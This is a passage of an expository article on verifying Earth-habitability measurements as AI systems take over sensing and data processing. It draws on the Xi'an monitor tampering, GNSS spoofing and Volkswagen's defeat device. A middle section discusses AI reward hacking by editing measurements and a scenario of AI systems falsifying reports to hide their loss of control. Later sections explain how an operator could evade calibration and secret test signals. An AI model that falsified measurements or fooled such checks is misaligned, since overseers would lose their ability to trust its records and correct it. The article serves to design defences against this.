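# Verifying measurements of Earth's habitability when AI systems run the monitoring

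## How a reading becomes a habitability figure, and which steps AI already runs

Scientists judge whether Earth can go on supporting people and ecosystems from a fairly small set of measured quantities, called habitability metrics, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, the thickness of the ozone layer, the heat in the oceans and the area under forest. Hardly anyone can check these metrics unaided. For example, nobody can feel the upper two kilometres of the sea warm by a hundredth of a degree. The judgement therefore depends on instruments, the standards laboratories use to calibrate them, and a great deal of software, parts of which are now AI systems.

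A reassuring figure could therefore mean either that the planet is well or that the record is false, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. People usually decide by trusting the organisations that run the instruments and noticing that several of them agree. That is reasonable while the organisations are separate and have little to gain from a particular answer. It is less reasonable if an AI system runs the sensors and the data pipeline, and even less so if the agreement comes from several copies of one system. Whether anyone could then detect a false record depends on where false values can enter and who has the access and motive to insert them.

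### Four metrics and the dangers they would reveal

Carbon dioxide concentration is the share of CO2 molecules in dry air. It was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now above 420. People would not notice a further rise of 50 parts per million by breathing. Stations such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which has records from 1958, measure the concentration by drawing air through an analyser. A rising concentration is a sign of further warming and, because seawater absorbs part of the gas, of more acidic oceans.

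Total ozone is the amount of ozone in a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. Scientists measure it in Dobson units. A typical column of 300 units would form a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C. Ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thin column means more skin cancer, eye damage, and harm to crops and plankton. The ozone hole is the area over Antarctica where total ozone is below 220 units.

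Ocean heat is the energy the sea has gained relative to a reference period. The oceans take up about nine tenths of the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, so ocean heat is a better guide than air temperature to whether the planet as a whole is still warming. Most of the data come from Argo, an international fleet of roughly 4,000 drifting floats that sink to 2,000 metres, measure temperature and salinity on the way up, and report by satellite. The dangers of a warming ocean are rising seas, marine heatwaves and the melting of ice shelves from below.

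Forest cover is the share of land under trees, and the figure depends on how tall and dense a stand must be to count. Analysts derive it mainly from satellite images. A fall means lost habitat, lost carbon storage and, in places like the Amazon, less rain downwind. Unlike with the other metrics, a person at a site can see whether the trees are standing, but people can't visit every site.

How long a false record could go undetected depends on how long the harm takes to become obvious without instruments. People living nearby may notice a cleared forest within a day. Extra ultraviolet light shows up in cancer statistics years later, and the full sea-level rise from heat already absorbed takes centuries.

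### From the instrument to a measured quantity

A measurement chain is the series of steps from a physical signal at an instrument to a published figure. The operator of a step is the person, organisation or AI system that runs it. The chains behind the four metrics differ in detail but follow the same outline. An instrument detects a physical signal, someone calibrates the instrument, and a communications link transmits the data. Software then converts the signal into the quantity of interest and removes bad values, a model or statistical method fills the gaps, and an organisation publishes the result.

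Calibration comes first, and every later step depends on it. An infrared CO2 analyser responds to air with an electrical signal. To find out which concentration each signal corresponds to, station staff regularly run gas of known CO2 content from cylinders through the analyser. Those cylinders were themselves calibrated against other cylinders, and so on back to primary standards that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) keeps for the world network. Such an unbroken, documented series of calibrations linking an instrument to a reference standard is called traceability. AI has changed little at this step because the gas standards are physical objects in laboratories that people run.

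At the transmission step, satellites produce more data than their radio links can comfortably carry, so engineers have reason to sort the data in orbit. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, tested a neural network that discarded cloudy images before sending anything down. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Earth Observation* (2026) records a March 2026 workshop in Brussels where François De Vieilleville of the company Agenium Space said that on-board AI takes up less memory on the satellite, handles more data and needs less bandwidth. But computing power is still scarce on satellites, so engineers have to tune any network tightly before sending it up.

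This use of AI is modest, but it matters for verification because there is no other copy of an image the satellite deletes. If the selection goes wrong, or if someone biases it, for example by dropping scenes in which forest has newly disappeared, auditors on the ground cannot re-examine the deleted images.

Next comes the retrieval, the calculation that turns what a remote instrument records, such as light at certain wavelengths, into a quantity such as ozone. The ground-based method that Gordon Dobson devised in the 1920s fits on one line. His instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Leaving out the scattering of light by air and dust, the ozone column X is

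X = [ln(I₀₁/I₀₂) − ln(I₁/I₂)] / [(α₁ − α₂) μ]

where I₁ and I₂ are the intensities at the instrument, I₀₁ and I₀₂ the intensities above the atmosphere, α₁ and α₂ the strength of ozone's absorption at the two wavelengths, and μ the length of the slanting light path relative to a vertical one. Only I₁ and I₂ come from the day's reading. The position of the Sun fixes μ, and the rest sits in a file. Suppose someone lowers the stored difference α₁ − α₂ by 10 percent. A true column of 200 Dobson units, low enough to count as ozone hole, then comes out as 222, and the hole is gone from that station's record although the instrument works perfectly.

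An auditor can at least open that file and compare the constant with laboratory values. In a learned retrieval, engineers replace the formula with a neural network fitted to pairs of instrument readings and known values. *Enhanced land surface data exploitation using machine learning in weather prediction systems* (de Rosnay, 2026) describes learned soil-moisture retrievals in use or development at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that also runs the European Union's atmosphere and climate services. It also describes learned observation operators, which work in the opposite direction, using a model's picture of the ground to calculate what a satellite should record. In both kinds of network, the equivalent of α is spread over thousands or millions of weights, so an auditor can't look it up and has to test the network on cases with known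 answers.

### Quality control and the filling of gaps

*Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF monitors the quality of its observations. Problems such as ageing sensors, maintenance and radio interference affect that quality every week and sometimes every day. The centre's main test is the background departure, which is the difference between an instrument's reading and the value the latest short-range forecast predicts for that time and place. Staff track the statistics of these departures by instrument, data type and region. Because millions of observations arrive daily, an automatic system raises the alarms. Other weather centres publish similar statistics from the same global network, so a centre can check whether an anomaly comes from its own processing or from the data everyone receives.

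This step now uses machine learning to improve on an older automatic procedure. Dahoui reported in *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies*, published in ECMWF's newsletter, that the existing checker detected problems well but was less good at judging their severity, because its statistical rule needed separate tuning for different kinds of observation. Several national weather services are testing their own machine-learning quality control.

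Dahoui, English and colleagues point out that the departure test is objective in one respect, because the forecast has not yet used the observation being tested. But the forecast has used earlier observations, so if a whole network drifts slowly in the same direction, the forecast can drift with it and the test can miss the error. A single instrument that suddenly departs from its neighbours will still stand out.

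Observations that pass quality control still leave most of the planet blank at any given moment. Weather centres fill the blanks by assimilation, which blends observations with a model's forecast. For a single quantity the rule is short:

analysis = background + K × (observation − background), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

The background is the forecast value, σ_b is its assumed error and σ_o is the assumed error of the observation. The background acts as a prior, meaning the value and uncertainty assumed before considering a measurement. Suppose the forecast for total ozone is 300 Dobson units and the observation is 220. If both have the same assumed error, K is one half and the analysis is 260. If the operator declares the instrument's error to be three times the forecast's, K drops to one tenth and the analysis is 292. The observation stays unaltered in the archive but has almost no effect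 on the map.

When a centre runs one assimilation system over decades of old observations, the product is a reanalysis, which researchers use to follow long-term change in the climate. Learned methods are starting to be used at this step too, for example to deal with the change in the record when a satellite fails and its data stop. *Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a neural network learned the difference between a model run without assimilation and the reanalysis that used the satellite data. For the year after its training period, the network reproduced the reanalysis closely and removed most of the model's tendency to overestimate carbon monoxide. This is a useful way to compensate for a lost satellite, and its developers call it a first step. However, the resulting map looks as though it used satellite data from that year, and only the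 documentation shows that it did not.

ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a learned alternative to ERA5, the reanalysis on which much of climate research relies. It covers 1981 to 2022, with a global state every six hours on a grid of about 112 kilometres. The model was trained without ERA5 and estimates each state from the preceding 30 hours of observations. It captured the long-term warming of the lower atmosphere and the effects of major volcanic eruptions. Its errors in upper-level winds were close to ERA5's when both were checked against observations that neither had used. It made very dry air too humid and hurricanes too weak.

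Once trained, it produced all 42 years in one working day. A sceptic with the raw observations could therefore build a second record of the atmosphere and compare it with the official one, which until now only a handful of institutions had the resources to do. The same speed would also let someone forge a complete and physically plausible history. ECMWF still treats ERA5 and its successor ERA6, now in production, as the trusted foundation.

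### Learned forecasts beside physical ones

Weather forecast models shape ozone maps and reanalyses by supplying the background for quality control and assimilation, although forecasts are not themselves habitability metrics. Forecasting is also where AI has advanced furthest into daily operation. ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally since 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the spread of possible outcomes, since 1 July 2025. The second version of both went live on 12 May 2026, the same day ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, the IFS (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF found that the AI systems forecast waves and snow cover better than the physics-based one.

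NOAA followed in December 2025 with a learned global model, a learned ensemble and a hybrid that combines the learned ensemble with the physics-based one. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the single model as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the learned ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, and in initial tests the hybrid consistently outperformed both ensembles it combines. NOAA therefore has a reason to keep running the physics-based ensemble even if tampering is not a concern.

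The arrangement is similar elsewhere. The UK Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* describes tests of Google's WeatherNext 3, which takes in live satellite and station data directly, while physics-based prediction still underlies the official forecasts and warnings. China's weather administration has launched AI models for its Fengyun satellites. Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026) describes one that analyses a typhoon every 15 minutes from more than 20 satellite products, taking 27 seconds each time, and writes the interpretation as text.

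Of the four metrics, this work bears most directly on total ozone. In *AIFS-COMPO*, Harder, Flemming and colleagues (2026) extended ECMWF's learned system to 187 variables, including total ozone, ozone at 13 pressure levels and several pollutants. They trained it on output up to the end of 2023 from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, the EU's programme for air quality and atmospheric gases, and tested it on 2024 against ground stations and balloon soundings withheld from training. It matched or beat the physical model for several important substances, and they used the Antarctic ozone hole as a case study for longer forecasts. The system that produced the training data had assimilated satellite retrievals of ozone, so a falsified retrieval would also have reached the training set. Within the study, only the balloon and ground-station measurements could have exposed it.

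The French organisation Mercator Ocean has a machine-learning model that forecasts ocean temperature and salinity ten days ahead in seconds to minutes. The organisation has also opened a public benchmark on which others can test such models for physical consistency. The published ocean heat record, by contrast, still starts from thermometers on floats.

Running a conventional system in parallel with a learned one helps less than it might seem to, for two reasons. First, the learned systems depend on the conventional ones. AIFS and the IFS both take their starting state from the same conventional assimilation, as Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*. When ECMWF changed that assimilation, AIFS forecasts from the new starting states became significantly worse and recovered only after retraining (ECMWF, 2026). Second, learned models at different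 centres share training data. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5. NOAA built its experimental ensemble by adjusting the weights of Google DeepMind's GraphCast, and notes that the result relies on ERA5 as well as on NOAA's own data. Some of the agreement between the two centres' learned models therefore comes from the data they share.

ECMWF is working on a system without the physical stage. Its *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) presented a prototype that forecasts in real time straight from observations. Two versions run every day, at resolutions of about 100 and 30 kilometres, and each works through the last 30 hours of data in six-hour windows before it forecasts. The prototype does not depend on the physical analysis, but it shares a repository of pre-processed observations with the conventional assimilation. Anyone who altered the data there would affect both systems. Engineers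 call this a common-mode failure, a single fault or act of tampering that affects several supposedly independent measurements at once.

The other reason is money. Harder and colleagues needed 50 seconds on one graphics processor for a five-day forecast that takes the physical model about 1,000 seconds on 8,000 conventional processors. No operator has announced that it will switch off its physical model, and ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) states that replacing physical modelling is not the aim. Boucher and colleagues do aspire to a purely learned chain from observation to forecast, but as a complementary stream. If the two streams are of similar quality and one is far cheaper, a budget committee may eventually question paying for both. Comparators can also disappear for more mundane reasons, as when ECMWF stopped running outside developers' machine-learning models in real time with its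 May 2026 upgrade.

The situation is better for raw data. ECMWF archives the observations that enter its direct-observation prototype along with the forecasts, so that people can compare them afterwards. Storage is not an obstacle, since European Commission figures show that ECMWF takes in about 6 terabytes of observations a day while its archive grows by nearly 1,000 terabytes, which puts observations at well under one percent of the growth. However, satellite operators process their data before a forecasting centre receives it, and the instrument's original counts stay with the operator, if they survive at all.

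### From processed data to the published indicator

The last steps turn measurements into something a minister or a newspaper can use, such as a forest-loss map, a national emission total, or a list of species present. AI does more of the work in these steps than in any earlier ones, partly because no physical formula can identify forest from the colours in a satellite image.

At the Brussels workshop, Luca Girardo of the European Space Agency demonstrated software that lets people who do not program train a detection model. They mark a few typical areas in an image, and the software applies the pattern at scale and maps changes such as deforestation. France's One Forest Vision programme monitors tropical forests with laser scanning and measurements on the ground, and produces indicators for the country's international commitments.

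A newer technique adds a step between image and map, in which a neural network compresses many satellite images of one place into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Places with similar images get similar numbers. Google DeepMind released a global set in 2025, with 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land in each year. In Brussels, a representative of the Polish company CloudFerro recommended embeddings for searching archives, spotting anomalies and training further models, because analysts can then work with compact embeddings instead of petabytes of images. But if a hundred research groups build forest maps on the same embeddings, anything the embedding model leaves out will be missing from all hundred maps. Anyone who doubts a map can still go back to the Landsat and Sentinel images, which remain in open archives, but this requires the labour that the embeddings were meant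 to save.

Facility-level emission estimates work similarly. Climate TRACE, a coalition of non-profit groups, companies and universities, estimates what individual power plants, steelworks and other sites emit. For some power plants, its members train models to recognise vapour plumes from cooling towers in satellite images and infer from them how hard the plant is running. They then multiply that activity by an emission factor, so the CO2 figure is calculated from visible steam rather than measured directly. Biologists also use AI to process data from microphones and cameras left in forests. BirdNET, a neural network from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology, assigns recorded sounds to bird species, and other networks sort camera-trap pictures. People can check a disputed record later only if the project kept the recording and not just the species name.

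For facility estimates and wildlife records, there is often no conventional system of comparable scale. Most sites and forests had no regular figure before the AI method, so the AI figure is welcome, but it can be compared only with sampling on the ground.

### Tool, operator, builder

"AI runs the monitoring" can mean very different things, and for verification they differ in what people could still do without the AI's cooperation.

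AI serves as a tool when it performs a calculation that people have chosen, on data that people hold, and people can repeat the calculation by other means. AIFS is a tool in this sense, and so are the neural-network modules that INERIS, France's institute for industrial risk, has added to its air-quality processing without replacing the physics-based core.

When AI acts as an operator, it runs a step itself. It decides which data to use, which instrument to treat as unreliable or which alarm to pass on, and people receive the result. AI already does this in narrow cases, such as selecting images in orbit and detecting anomalies, though at ECMWF scientists still decide what to do about an alarm. Begüm Demir of the Technical University of Berlin described another example at the Brussels workshop. Users can no longer choose sensibly among the more than 160 open-source AI models for satellite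 images, so her group built an AI agent that ranks the candidates for a given task.

As a builder, AI would design or make the sensors, write the firmware and processing code, and lay out the network that carries the data. People could still demand raw data and calibration certificates and have the hardware inspected, but all three would come from the same builder.

In 2026, AI is still far from building these monitoring systems itself. People designed the instruments behind all four metrics and maintain the gas standards, and public agencies that answer to governments own the archives. Programmers now widely use AI assistance, so these pipelines probably already include some AI-written code that colleagues review. Even fully operating the pipelines is still some way off for AI. The Brussels participants concluded that most production chains do not yet integrate trust and explainability,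 and that round-the-clock service needs people in the loop. But AI forecasting is advancing quickly. ECMWF's first operational AI forecast dates from February 2025, and less than two years later a learned system was forecasting from live observations without any physical analysis.

### Who might falsify the record, and why

Measurement tampering means changing what measurements show so that a result looks good when it is not. Several different parties could have reason to do it, and a defence that stops one may not stop another.

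A misaligned AI, one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, might tamper because its training rewarded good measurements. If developers reward a forest-management system for high forest cover in the data, planting trees and editing the map earn the same reward, and editing takes less work. AI models have already interfered with their own measurements in experiments, at a much smaller scale. An AI with a goal other than good measurements may also tamper, to keep people calm until they can no longer interfere with it.

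Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored the first motive in a fictional scenario in 2021. Machine-learning systems take over factories, finance and defence, and their decisions become too complicated to judge on the merits, so people judge them by their results. Some early frauds come to light. In one, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In another, drones in a military exercise give up a city but corrupt the communications so that all seems well from outside. People respond sensibly by punishing any fraud they discover, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors, but the systems learn to produce reports that hold up under later correction. Meanwhile, machines build a growing share of the sensors and communication lines. In the end, the systems take over all the reporting at once, and people keep seeing good news on their screens after they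 have lost all control.

This is a scenario, not a finding, and Christiano called it informal. He assumed that aligning AI would be harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he actually expected. He also thought it somewhat improbable that every system's aims would extend so neatly from its training. In one variant, an AI's aims concern only the data that reach its own training process, so it falsifies nothing else. In another, it leaves the sensor readings accurate but disables people's ability to respond, so a true record of decline would be of little use.

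The middle of the story is the part most relevant to Earth monitoring. Punishing fraud after it is discovered works only if it is eventually discovered. A client whose adviser has invested in a fraud finds out when they try to withdraw their money. The ocean heat record has no client who would find out this way, and by the time the ocean's behavior reveals the error, the systems that falsified the record may be several generations out of date.

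Tampering can also distort a metric without any coordination. Suppose a thousand AI-run firms each control the sensors on their own chimneys or in their own timber concessions, and each skews its figures because its competitors do. If every firm understates its emissions by a tenth, the reported total is a tenth too low. Metrics added up from local reports are vulnerable to this. CO2 concentration is much less vulnerable, because the air over Mauna Loa contains everybody's emissions mixed together and no firm owns the station.

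A government that wants to hide deforestation, or a company with a permit at stake, could order an obedient AI to falsify the record. Research on making AI follow its owner's wishes would then help them commit fraud. People gave such orders long before AI. Volkswagen's engine software, exposed in 2015, detected emissions tests and reduced the pollutants in the exhaust only while the tests ran. Falsifying a national measurement network's data used to require many technicians to stay silent, and any of them might talk to a journalist. If software does the technicians' work, far fewer people need to be involved.

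Wrong figures are very often nobody's fault. Sensors age, radio interference corrupts readings, and learned models are applied to conditions outside their training data. Judging by how often ECMWF has to deal with faulty observations, plain error should be the first guess when a figure looks wrong. Error does not adapt to the checks, so three unrelated tests have three chances of catching a drifting thermometer. A capable falsifier who knows about the tests will look for a false value that passes all three.

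## False signals at the instrument

The instrument is the earliest point at which someone can falsify a habitability metric. Even a working, freshly calibrated instrument can record a false value if someone changes the air, water or scene it samples, sends it a false physical or radio signal (sensor spoofing), or builds it to behave differently during a test. The best-documented cases did not involve AI, but they show how much access each method requires and how people eventually discovered the deception.

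### Blocked air inlets in Xi'an

In February and early March 2016, district officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked the air inlets of state pollution monitors with cotton. The cotton disturbed the airflow, which lowered the recorded levels of fine particles. According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), four government employees did this 28 times. The director of one district's environment bureau had told the head of its monitoring unit to do whatever it took to lower the readings, and officials' performance appraisals depended on them.

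These officials did not run the station. The environment ministry had hired a company from Wuhan to maintain it and barred unauthorised people from entering, according to a summary of the court case by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The head of the district unit got hold of a key and memorised the password to the monitors when the station moved to another roof. Every step after the inlet worked as designed. The instrument measured the air that got through, and the values went every hour to the national monitoring centre, which published them immediately.

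Readings from neighbouring stations exposed fraud in China's air monitoring. On the evening of 5 March, one station's reading for coarser particles dropped by 41 percent in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14 percent. The next afternoon, its reading more than doubled within an hour, while readings at nearby stations barely changed. In a second district, one site reported about 15 micrograms of the finest particles per cubic metre when other sites there reported over four times as much. The national centre noticed the low figures in a routine audit on 5 March, a month after the first obstruction. Seven people went to prison for 15 to 22 months. By then the ministry had already used the distorted data in its rankings of 74 cities and reported them to China's cabinet.

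Cotton was a crude tool because the officials could not choose how far readings would fall, and readings changed abruptly whenever they put the cotton in or took it out. A steady reduction of ten percent would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary differences between neighbouring sites. The court record also covers only people who were caught.

Calibration is a poor defence against tampering with the air at a CO2 station's inlet. The reference gas usually enters the analyser downstream of the inlet, so the calibration succeeds whatever someone has done to the air there. Raising a reading is easy, because human breath contains roughly a hundred times as much CO2 as outside air and any visitor can breathe into the inlet. Someone who wants the planet to look healthier has to lower the readings, which requires supplying the inlet with air that has had some of its CO2 removed, continuously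 for years.

### False and drowned-out navigation signals

Many environmental instruments rely on satellite navigation systems, such as GPS and Galileo, to determine where and when they took a measurement. The satellites orbit more than 20,000 kilometres up, and *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* notes that their signals reach the ground weaker than thermal noise, the random electrical noise present in any receiver. The 2025 study distinguishes jamming attacks from spoofing attacks. Jamming transmits enough unwanted energy to stop the receiver from working, which leaves a gap in the record. Spoofing imitates the satellites so that the receiver calculates a wrong position or time, which then enters the record.

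The best evidence on the scale of interference comes from aviation. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a working paper of the UN's civil aviation agency, includes measurements by six countries around the Baltic. The interfering signals were between ten and 100,000 times as strong as the strongest satellite signals. Monthly counts of affected flights from January to April 2025 total 122,607. Documented false positions are much rarer. Between November 2024 and February 2025, a transmitter at Rostov in southern Russia made 293 flights report positions on a circle around the city. The paper mentions other spoofers but gives no flight counts for them.

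In March 2025 a board of the UN's telecommunication agency concluded that the sources of the satellite navigation interference were on Russian territory. On 3 October 2025 ICAO's assembly condemned both Russia and North Korea for such interference. Moscow has denied the charges (The Star, *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming*, 2025). No international body has the means to make a state stop. By 26 August 2026, Poland's telecommunications institute had recorded major disruptions along the country's north coast on 63 percent of the month's days (Parsonson, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*, 2026). Even an obvious attack can be hard to attribute. After interference over Stockholm in November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off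 its tracker (Katola, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, 2026).

The interference has also affected environmental data. Meteorologists calculate wind speed from the changing position of a weather balloon. *Finland suspects Russia jams GPS signals vital for weather balloons*, in The Barents Observer, reports that the Finnish station at Sodankylä lost that position several times, which left data missing. Interference can also make data false. For *The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East*, Ieropoulos (2024) received radio transmissions from weather balloons between October 2023 and June 2024. Starting on 18 November 2023, a cluster of them appeared to come from Beirut because their positions had been spoofed. Even if the thermometers on those balloons worked perfectly, a temperature recorded under the wrong location is false for that location. Ieropoulos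 warns that this harms weather forecasts, though he did not measure by how much.

Radio interference can also disrupt satellite measurements. In radio occultation, a receiver in low orbit watches a navigation satellite rise or set behind the Earth and records how far the atmosphere bends its signal, from which scientists calculate temperature and humidity. *Assessing the impact of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Radio Occultation Measurements* (Parra Ortega, 2024) compared the soundings that Europe's Metop weather satellites should have made, given their orbits, with those they delivered. Missed and degraded soundings clearly increased from 2021 to 2024, particularly over Eastern Europe, in line with reported interference. The study also found that the interference affected some missions more than others and that some of the degraded soundings probably had other causes. *GNSS Signal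 Jamming as Observed From Radio Occultation* (Wu, 2024) used such soundings to monitor the jamming.

Parra Ortega's comparison is a good check for missing data because anyone who knows the orbits can repeat it, but it can't reveal a sounding that arrives on time with a false value. To detect one, an observer needs a second quantity that the spoofer does not control. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lists symptoms pilots should look for, including sudden shifts in time and an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. Ground speed comes from satellite navigation and airspeed from air pressure, so a false radio signal changes only the ground speed.

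### Volkswagen's two modes

The laboratory equipment that tested Volkswagen's diesel cars measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars altered their exhaust during the test. In 2006 the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They concluded that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the standard test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that this was possible because regulators published the driving pattern used in the test. On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

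Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Their results, published in March 2014, showed that certain Volkswagens emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. This did not settle the matter, because for over 18 months Volkswagen staff offered regulators innocent technical explanations. The company also claimed that an update that improved the cheating was a fix for durability and emissions problems.

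The Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for such devices. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers. The longest sentence was four and a half years, for the former head of diesel-engine development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

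A sensor could be programmed to report accurately only while it is being calibrated. Calibration gas from a cylinder is dry and steady, unlike outdoor air, and technicians often run it on a fixed schedule. Software in the analyser could recognise that pattern and bias the readings at all other times, and the calibration log would still show no errors. A verifier should therefore prefer a test that looks like ordinary operation and happens at a time the operator can't predict.

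### Detectors that use physical limits

Where a station has no neighbours to compare it with, a detector can check whether a reading is physically possible given the instrument's own past. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tests this idea on a standard aircraft-engine dataset. A learned model reads a window of sensor values and estimates how many more operating cycles the engine will last. The attacker slightly alters the recorded sensor values to shift this estimate, either to have a healthy engine replaced or to hide that an engine is failing.

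The detector relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never increases and falls by at most one cycle for every cycle the engine runs. It projects its last few accepted estimates forward to the present and raises an alarm if the new estimate is too far above or below the result. It doesn't add an estimate that raises an alarm to the accepted history, so a detected attack cannot corrupt later comparisons.

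In a test on 10,196 windows, the detector raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of clean data, within its target of 5 percent. For an attacker who stayed below the alarm threshold, the success rate fell from 52.9 to 4.6 percent for attacks on healthy engines, and from 15.1 percent to zero for attempts to hide a failing engine. An older kind of detector, which measures how statistically unusual the data are, did much worse, and an attacker who adapted to it evaded detection on about half the windows. Setting a fixed permitted range for the estimate also failed, because when a failing engine is made to look healthy, the false estimate is still well within the range.

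These results are good, but they carry over only partly to Earth monitoring. The researchers altered recorded numbers instead of sending a physical signal to a sensor. Few habitability metrics also follow a rule as strict as engine wear. Total ozone, for example, can rise or fall considerably from one day to the next, so a detector has to allow large changes and can miss a false value among them. A detector with a 2.7 percent false alarm rate would also raise around 840 false alarms a day if it checked hourly readings from 1,300 stations, about the size of the Chinese ministry's network.

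More seriously, Arunkumar and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the detector, its thresholds or the data used to set them. That is a normal assumption for an outside attacker. If the operator is cheating, the detector has to run somewhere they can't reach, on readings they haven't already altered.

### Secret test signals

In challenge-response testing, the verifier adds a known signal to what the instrument measures, keeps the timing secret, and checks that the signal appears in the output. An operator who makes up readings, or replays last year's, doesn't know when the signal should appear.

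Suppose a verifier seals a small device to the outside of a CO2 station's inlet. In half of N measuring intervals, chosen at random, the device adds enough gas to raise the concentration by a parts per million. The verifier later calculates

D = (average reading with added gas) − (average reading without)

D should be close to a for a genuine record and close to zero for an invented one. If readings vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of D is 2σ/√N. With a = 1, σ = 2 and N = 400, the standard error is 0.2, so the two cases are five standard errors apart. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever D is below 0.5, they have about a 0.6 percent chance of accusing an honest operator and the same chance of missing a fabricated record. The verifier knows when the device added gas, so they can subtract the added gas from the readings afterwards and leave the climate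 record intact.

The test is weaker against an operator who keeps the instrument running and edits its output. If the operator subtracts 10 parts per million from every reading, both averages fall by 10 and D doesn't change. If the operator scales every reading down by a tenth, D falls from 1 to 0.9, a change of half a standard error, which is too small to detect. To detect that change at five standard errors, the verifier would need 40,000 intervals or a much larger dose of gas. So the test shows that the output responds to the air at the inlet, but not that the reported level is right.

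To check the level, the verifier has to replace the whole sample with gas whose concentration only they know. This brings back the Volkswagen problem, because the operator may recognise the gas as a test and report it correctly. The verifier can make the test harder to recognise by using moist air with realistic fluctuations and varying the timing.

Where the signal enters also matters. The Xi'an monitors, whose inlets were blocked with cotton, would have passed a test that introduced the signal behind the inlet, whereas particles released outside might have revealed the blockage. The signal must also be kept secret from the operator, because an operator who built the injection device, or who can hear its valve open, can add the expected response to an invented record.

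Some quantities are too large to test by secretly changing them and checking whether the published figure changes. Researchers have tested methane-detecting satellites this way, by releasing measured amounts of gas at rates they did not disclose to the satellite teams. The method works for methane because a single source makes a plume the satellites can detect. Nobody can make a comparable change to the ozone layer over a continent or the temperature of an ocean basin.

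### What an outsider can reach and what only the operator can do

A single ground station is the easiest target for an outsider. Someone with a key and a few minutes can alter what it samples, though this affects only that station, and its readings may stand out against those of its neighbours. Distance gives it some protection from radio attacks. In ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*, an air traffic controller explains that the Earth's curvature shields Tallinn Airport from Russian transmitters, while aircraft higher up receive the interference. A balloon can therefore launch free of interference and then rise into it. Argo floats are scattered over the open ocean, and an outsider would have to find a great many of them and falsify their readings to shift the global ocean heat figure.

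A satellite radiometer, which measures the light or microwaves coming from the Earth, is much harder to deceive from outside. An attacker would have to send false radiation at the right wavelengths into its view on every pass, and would still alter only the readings for the area around the transmitter. Ground transmitters do disturb some microwave radiometers, but the interference usually appears as bright patches that analysts learn to recognise.

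For its operator, the same radiometer is easier to falsify than a ground station. The operator decides where it points and when it views its onboard calibration target, and can upload new software. Changing one constant affects every measurement the satellite makes around the globe. An inspector can visit a station in Xi'an and find the cotton, but nobody can visit the satellite, so people learn about its condition only through the operator's radio link.

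An outsider can block an inlet, jam a receiver or feed it a false position, but these attacks mostly affect one place and often have visible side effects. Other attacks require control of the instrument's software or commands. Someone with that control can make an instrument recognise a calibration and report accurately only while it lasts, pass a secret test signal through while shifting the level of the readings, or apply the same small bias to every instrument in a fleet so that none stands out. The operator has this control, and so does an intruder who breaks into the control system.

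Detection took longer when the falsifier used more control over the readings. Pilots can notice lost navigation signals during the flight. Beijing took a month to notice the Xi'an officials, who had the monitors' password but, in the court's account, falsified the readings only by interfering with the air samplers. Volkswagen's engineers, who controlled the software, cheated from the 2009 model year until they were caught in 2015. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the likely reason is that changing the software lets a falsifier choose a value that looks normal. An AI system that built and operated the instruments would have at least as much control as those engineers, and a digital signature added only after its software had altered a reading would authenticate the altered value.

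## Data processing that can hide a real change

The software that processes an instrument's readings relies on assumptions about what the atmosphere is normally like. If the atmosphere changes in a way those assumptions don't allow for, the software can understate the change or reject it as an error, even when the instrument recorded it correctly. This can happen by accident, but an operator who wants to hide a change can also cause it by adjusting a setting, without altering the readings.

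### Why a retrieval needs a prior

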